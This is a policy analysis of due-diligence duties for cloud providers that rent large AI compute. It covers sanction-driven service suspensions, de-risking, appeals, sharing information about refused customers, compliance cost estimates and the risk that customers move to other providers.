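Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in India, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft cut off its services within days. Nayara's staff lost access to their email and company data, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). They switched to an Indian company, Rediff, to communicate.

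Outlook Business reported that Nayara had received no advance warning or help with a transition. According to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that Microsoft was withholding the company's data even though its licences were fully paid. Nayara also disputed the legal ground for the suspension, blaming Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions in a statement quoted in WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025).

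Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored service in full just before the hearing on 30 July, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). Microsoft said it was still talking to the EU about continuing the service. The two sides settled, so the court did not decide whether the suspension was lawful.

The same court has since ruled provisionally in a similar dispute. The German software company SAP suspended its support for Nayara in July 2025 over the same sanctions, and in September 2026 the court ordered SAP's Indian subsidiary to resume it. The contract gave Indian law priority over conflicting foreign rules, and the court found that the abrupt suspension was on its face a breach, according to Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026). SAP had argued that its German parent could face criminal liability, but the court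 held that the Indian subsidiary could provide the support.

Nayara was without SAP's support for almost 14 months. A cloud provider could be in SAP's position if the November rule required it to stop serving a customer and a foreign court ordered it to continue. A clause allowing any suspension that US export law requires would help if the local court were willing to enforce it.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025

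In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms of service. After the report, Microsoft ordered another review.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, on the ground that it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Its reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records and messages and did not open the customer's files. They found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft already held those records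 before the reporting, but it did not know what to look for in them until journalists published their findings.

Microsoft told Israeli officials of its decision about a week before the announcement, the Guardian reported. The unit had apparently already moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands, within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. No court case tested the decision. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry, so this was closer to suspending particular workloads than to closing an account.

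None of these customers lost access to chips during a large training run. Still, a customer with a saved model could leave as easily as Unit 8200 did, since a 960-gigabyte model file is less than a thousandth the size of Unit 8200's archive.

### Refusing whole groups of customers

Banks sometimes respond to tougher rules by dropping an entire class of clients instead of judging each one, a practice called de-risking. Money transmitters, charities working in conflict zones and banks in small countries have lost accounts this way. The number of active correspondent banks, which handle payments for foreign banks, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that banks de-risk mainly for profit, since small accounts did not earn enough to justify the cost of checking them.

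Cloud providers could make the same calculation. Suppose the Norwegian data center earns $2.7 million a year in profit from a Singapore company renting 760 H100s, and would lose $500 million if the United States stopped it from buying more chips. It would do better to refuse the company if it saw more than about a 0.5% chance that the company was secretly Chinese and that Washington would blame the data center:

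$2.7 million ÷ $500 million = 0.54%

Few young companies with foreign investors could prove that their risk was that low. A customer that brought the provider $35 million a year in profit would pass the same test with a risk of up to 7%, so the smaller foreign customers near the threshold would suffer most.

Regulators could reduce providers' incentive to refuse legitimate customers by punishing them for poor checks rather than for every bad customer they accept. A provider that traced a customer's owners, asked who controlled it and kept the evidence would then have little to fear from an honest mistake. The law could also require a reason for refusal specific to the customer, so that "Singapore reseller" would not be enough. Federal civil rights law already forbids racial discrimination in contracts, which should make providers wary of refusing American start-ups because their founders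 were born in China.

### Providers that compete with their customers

A cloud company that builds its own AI models benefits from suspending a rival laboratory, because the suspension sets the rival back and frees the chips it was using. A cloud company that owns part of a laboratory is instead tempted to overlook due diligence questions the laboratory hasn't answered.

Suppliers consider competition when they decide whom to serve. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a coding start-up. Windsurf said it had received less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic was open about its reason, but a cloud provider with a due diligence duty could cut off a customer's access for the same reason and record the decision as a failed ownership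 check.

A customer that is cut off can also easily accuse the provider of bias. Parler alleged that Amazon had cut it off to help Twitter. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington called the evidence for this "dwindlingly slight", partly because Amazon did not yet host Twitter's main service and so could not have suspended it for similar posts.

A provider could separate its compliance staff from its AI business, but both would report to the same chief executive. Where the provider competes with the customer or owns a significant stake in it, the regulator should approve any suspension lasting more than a few days. The regulator should also review decisions to keep serving such a customer despite a failed check, since nobody else would complain about those decisions.

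### A right of appeal

US banks have generally been able to close an account without explaining why. For payment accounts opened since April 2026, British providers must normally give customers 90 days' notice and a specific reason for closure, with exceptions for suspected crime. The customer can then take a complaint to an ombudsman. A high-compute customer has more at stake than most bank customers and fewer alternative providers, so it has at least as good a claim to a reason and a review.

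Lawsuits are too slow to replace an appeals process, as Nayara's 14 months without SAP's support show. Under a faster system, a manager who had no part in the decision might answer the customer within two working days, and a panel appointed by the regulator might rule within ten days. The panel would need engineers who can read network data and people who understand shareholder agreements. Until the panel ruled, the provider would keep the customer's data intact and would not rent the customer's chips to anyone else.

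Those ten days would cost $4.8 million for 10,000 chips, and under many contracts the customer would owe the money even if it had done nothing wrong. Waiving the bill if the customer wins would be fairer, but a provider that expected to lose $4.8 million might be afraid to suspend anyone. The regulator could cover the cost when the provider had followed the rules and made a reasonable mistake.

A customer on a government list has no reason to appeal to the provider, because the provider did not put it there. The customer can dispute whether it is the company on the list, but otherwise it has to ask the government to remove its name.

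### When the customer goes elsewhere

Customers who are refused service may continue what they were doing with another provider. Parler found other hosts, and Unit 8200 reportedly had one in mind before Microsoft acted. Critics can argue that refusal only moves a dangerous customer from a careful provider that might have noticed misuse to a careless one.

A refused customer may move to another provider. That is a good reason to prefer a cap or closer monitoring when the provider merely has doubts, but a weaker reason to serve a customer that has lied about its owners. Moving takes time, and 10,000 connected chips are much harder to find at short notice than a web host. The provider that refuses can also make the move harder to hide by telling the regulator.

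### What a refusal tells other people

Routine reports cover customers that rent chips, so a company that a provider turns away would not appear in them. A regulator could first learn of the company from a notice of refusal. If another provider reports the same company as a customer a month later, the regulator can ask how the company passed that provider's checks.

A regulator learns little from the bare fact that a provider refused an applicant. Suppose providers turn away 20 large applicants in a year, 12 because they could not pay, five because they would not name their investors, two because nobody could verify their papers, and one because it lied. Most of the names on a list of all 20 would be applicants who were short of money. Providers should therefore state in the notice which check failed and what they had asked, and should not report refusals made for ordinary commercial reasons.

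The 2024 proposal would have required less information than this. Each year, providers would have told Commerce how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified, when they planned to close those accounts, and how they would stop the same people from opening new ones. The proposal did not specifically require the customers' names. An annual form would also often arrive after a refused customer had found another provider.

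Telling other providers directly about a refused customer raises antitrust problems. A company may generally choose its own customers, but US law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, which can include jointly boycotting a customer. Parler's antitrust claim failed because it had no evidence of any agreement between Amazon and Twitter. An Amazon executive testified that company policy was never to discuss one customer with another. A provider that regularly shared information about refused customers with other providers could not make the same defence.

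Companies may still lawfully share facts in some circumstances. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about contractors who were exploiting fixed prices by ordering more cement than their jobs needed. The companies were protecting themselves against fraud and had not agreed on whom to supply. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law.

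The 2024 proposal would have let providers share "threat information" with each other despite its limits on access to customer records. That would probably cover a report that a reseller's clients were attacking hospitals, but it is less clear whether it would cover a report that a start-up had refused to name an investor.

It would be safer for providers to report each refusal to the regulator or another neutral body, which would pass on only the company's registration number, the check it failed and the date. Each provider that received this information would then make its own checks and decision. If every provider automatically refused anyone on the list, the effect would be much like a boycott, and one provider's mistake could shut a laboratory out of the whole market. American lenders that reject a person because of a credit report must say so and name the agency that supplied it, so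 that the person can correct errors. A refused laboratory should have the same right, and its entry should be removed once it passes the check.

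## Compliance costs and the loss of customers to other providers

Checking a high-compute customer takes staff time, legal advice and sometimes an outside investigator. The provider pays these costs first and may recover some of them through higher prices. The customer has to collect documents and answer questions, and taxpayers fund the regulator. Providers would lose far more if customers left for a foreign cloud or bought their own chips to avoid the checks.

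### Commerce's estimate for the 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the 2024 proposed IaaS rule would cost US companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the bureau did not know how many companies sell cloud infrastructure. For the low figure, it counted 25 core providers and assumed 20 would need a new identification programme. For the high figure, it added all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, though it thought the rule would not affect most of them.

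Running a programme would cost each company roughly $14,000 to $93,000 a year. The bureau assumed that a company would check 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, at $39 each. It counted only the time of managers and lawyers, not software or lost customers. It said it lacked the data to put a precise dollar value on the benefits.

### What the industry objected to

Friedman reports in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* that the bureau received nearly 500 comments. Many cloud companies and their trade associations said the $39 estimate was far too low. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, contrasted it with a 2022 survey by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks. Banks in that survey spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would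 need at least a year of engineering work and over $1 million to set up a programme.

Much of the work would be hard to automate. BSA (2024), a software trade association, pointed out that staff would have to examine company documents from around the world in many languages. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), made the same point and predicted long delays for new customers.

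These objections are strong against checking every foreign account, but weaker against checking only the largest customers. Egan and Heim reply that a scheme with a high compute threshold would affect few customers, and that the few providers able to serve them are among the best resourced. BSA partly agrees. It supports know-your-customer duties aimed at the most capable models, and suggested requiring reports only when a foreign customer uses a very large amount of training compute, such as 10^26 operations. Friedman (2024) reports in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that Microsoft, which had called for know-your-customer duties in 2023, asked Commerce for targeted checks without "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements".

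Another objection is that identity checks would take money from better defences. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include major cloud companies, warned that some providers would stop offering free services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. The bureau answered by exempting providers with good programmes for preventing abuse. CCIA said many companies would not rely on an exemption that Commerce could revoke at any time, without notice or appeal. A provider that had to check only a dozen high-compute customers would be unlikely to end a free service to pay for the checks.

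Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, rejected the comparison with banks because banks work under international standards, whereas foreign cloud companies generally do not verify identities. American providers would therefore bear a cost that their rivals avoid. Egan and Heim also see this as a problem. They propose an international body for compute modelled on the one for banks, but would still have the United States go first.

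### Why bank spending is a poor guide

Financial institutions spent about $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022, according to figures that Egan and Heim cite from LexisNexis Risk Solutions. The company, which sells compliance tools, surveys people who work in compliance and projects their answers to the whole industry. Its global estimate for the following year was $206.1 billion, a quarter lower, so these figures are only rough estimates.

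Most of this money pays for work on a scale that cloud providers would not face. Besides identifying customers, banks screen payments and investigate millions of alerts. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition reports that in the Fenergo survey, 97% of banks had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees managing customer checks, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 checks a month. At 3,000 checks a month, one bank would need about four days to check 400 customers, the number of high-compute customers assumed earlier.

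The average cost of a bank review could also be too low an estimate for a $175 million cloud customer, which deserves much more attention than most bank customers.

### What one customer might cost

Suppose the start-up in Texas has an offshore shareholder and its provider has to investigate one suspicious event during the year. The table uses the bureau's hourly rates of $118 for a manager and $157 for a lawyer, which include overheads. The hours and the investigator's fee are assumptions.

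| Duty | Manager hours | Lawyer hours | Outside fees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 8 | 0 | 0 | $944 |
| Ownership | 40 | 20 | $10,000 | $17,860 |
| Purpose | 16 | 4 | 0 | $2,516 |
| Monitoring, four hours a week | 208 | 0 | 0 | $24,544 |
| Re-verification | 20 | 0 | 0 | $2,360 |
| Routine reports | 20 | 0 | 0 | $2,360 |
| One suspicion | 40 | 20 | 0 | $7,860 |
| Total | 352 | 44 | $10,000 | $58,444 |

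The start-up pays about $20,000 an hour for its 10,000 chips, so a year of checks costs the provider about three hours' rent, or 0.03% of the contract. If the cost were ten times as high, it would be 0.3%. The estimate excludes the cost of setting up the system and of any lawsuit over a refusal.

The checks would cost about $23 million a year for all 400 customers. A regulator's compute office with 20 staff would add about $13 million a year, or about $33,000 for each high-compute customer, if it cost as much per head as FinCEN. FinCEN's 2024 budget was $229 million for 350 staff, or about $654,000 each.

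Delay could be much more expensive than staff time. Banks in the Fenergo survey took 31 to 210 days to complete a review. If the start-up's 10,000 chips stood idle for that long, the lost rent would be:

- for 31 days, $14.9 million
- for 210 days, about $101 million.

BSA asked Commerce to let customers use their accounts while checks continue, but this would be too risky with high-compute customers. A provider could avoid most of the delay from finishing the checks first by starting them when negotiations begin, because large contracts take time to negotiate and the provider may still have to install the chips.

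### The same duties at a small GPU cloud

Now suppose a small specialist GPU cloud has one high-compute customer, which rents 760 H100s for about $13.3 million a year. The customer needs only 352 hours of a manager's time, but the company has nobody with the right skills and hires a full-time specialist for $236,000. It also pays the $16,908 in legal and investigator's fees and spreads a $1 million set-up cost over five years:

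$236,000 + $16,908 + $200,000 ≈ $453,000 a year

That is 3.4% of the customer's rent and about 17% of the $2.7 million profit assumed earlier for a contract of this size. The estimate of the set-up cost may be too high, since the coalition's member had in mind a system for many small accounts.

If a hyperscaler with 50 high-compute customers spent $5 million on set-up, spreading that cost over five years would add only $20,000 a year per customer. A uniform rule would therefore favour the largest providers, even if every provider did the same checks.

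Voci proposed lighter duties for some providers, depending on their size, products and risk. The bureau had considered excluding small companies entirely but rejected the idea because attackers could use them. A size exemption would also show dishonest high-compute customers which providers to approach.

Helping small providers share the cost would be safer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes work on a "consortium" approach, through which providers might qualify together for an exemption from the identity checks. Small providers could similarly share compliance staff. If ten providers like the one above shared two specialists and one $1 million system, each would pay about $84,000 a year, or 0.6% of its customer's rent. The specialists would have to keep each provider's customer records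 separate from its competitors'.

### Would customers move to foreign clouds?

Amazon Web Services told Commerce that the 2024 proposal could drive customers to foreign providers and "less secure on-premises infrastructure" (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected business customers to have a particularly strong incentive to leave, because they would have to disclose sensitive information about their owners and keep it up to date.

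The cost of the checks alone would not make the start-up in Texas move. A one-cent difference in the price of a chip-hour changes its annual bill by $876,000, about 15 times what its provider would spend on checking it. A customer would be more likely to leave because it did not want the provider or the US government to have the information the checks collect.

ITIF gives some evidence that this concern can affect policy abroad. France's security label for cloud services effectively excludes American companies because of fears that US law lets the US government obtain their customers' data. ITIF predicted that reports on foreign AI training would provoke a similar response. Egan and Heim also worried that checks required only in the US would drive away privacy-conscious customers.

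Events in 2025 and 2026 do not show whether due diligence would drive customers away from US cloud providers, because the United States had no general duty to check cloud customers in those years. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule did provoke protests in 2025 from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster, but it would have limited how many chips many countries could buy, which is a much larger burden than filling in forms. In October 2025, after US sanctions against its prosecutor, the International Criminal Court said it would replace Microsoft's office software with a European product. The court was worried about losing access, and office software is much easier to replace than a cluster of 10,000 chips.

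The November 2026 remote access rule is too new to provide much evidence of its effects, because its February 2027 licensing deadline has not passed. Early reaction has come from lawyers advising the industry. Morrison Foerster expects "major implications for a broad set of industries" and advises companies to consider raising concerns with the agency, directly or through trade associations.

Moving abroad is also less effective against this rule than it would have been against the 2024 proposal. The proposal applied to American providers, so a customer could have avoided it by renting from a French company. Because the November rule applies to the chips, a Shenzhen company that leaves the Norwegian data center for a French provider using the same Nvidia chips will face the same threshold. It could instead split its work among unlinked data centers, switch to Chinese chips, or move to a data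 center in the United States, where the rule may not apply.

The rule may also help American providers compete in Malaysia and the four other countries where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fears diversion, because companies with a US parent are exempt from the licence requirement there. A customer that wants chips quickly could so have reason to choose an American provider. BIS says it wants to promote "the global adoption of American technology", but local providers could fairly complain that the rule puts them at a disadvantage.

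### Would customers build their own data centers?

At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including servers and networking, 10,000 H100s would cost the start-up $400 million, excluding the building and electricity. No sensible company would spend that just to save $58,444 on checks, but a company with something to hide might spend it to avoid scrutiny.

Large developers have reasons other than avoiding checks to build their own data centers. Elon Musk's AI company xAI rented about 24,000 H100s from Oracle, then chose in 2024 to build its next cluster itself because, Musk said, it would be faster. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for its own data centers in the United States, and it has continued to rent from cloud companies. If customers started buying chips to avoid checks, lawmakers could put similar duties on chip sellers and on companies that supply their own computing.

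### Paying for checks and losing a group of customers

A provider can add the cost of checking a customer to that customer's bill, but if the customer leaves, the provider loses all the profit from the contract. At the 20% profit margin assumed earlier, a $175 million contract yields $35 million a year in profit, enough to pay for checks on about 600 customers.

Suppose a provider has 50 such customers. Checking them all costs $2.9 million a year. If five European laboratories leave because they do not want their training plans reported to the US government, the provider loses profit at a rate of $175 million a year until it replaces them. CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog suggests that demand is strong, so the provider may replace them quickly. In a weaker market, the chips could sit idle for months.

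A shorter form would save the provider some staff time but would not bring those laboratories back if they objected to who received the information. Sending the reports to the laboratories' own governments might bring them back. Voci suggested limiting identity checks to customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting those from allied countries. That would keep many legitimate customers, but the provider would still have to trace the owners of a Singapore company to learn whether someone in Shenzhen controlled it.

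Sometimes a provider loses customers because the law stops it from serving them. If BIS refuses a licence for the Norwegian data center to keep renting 1,000 H100s to a Shenzhen company, the data center loses about $17.5 million a year in rent, however little it spends on due diligence. Ending that business is part of the rule's purpose. Whether the United States benefits depends partly on whether the Shenzhen company trains less or finds enough Chinese chips to carry on.
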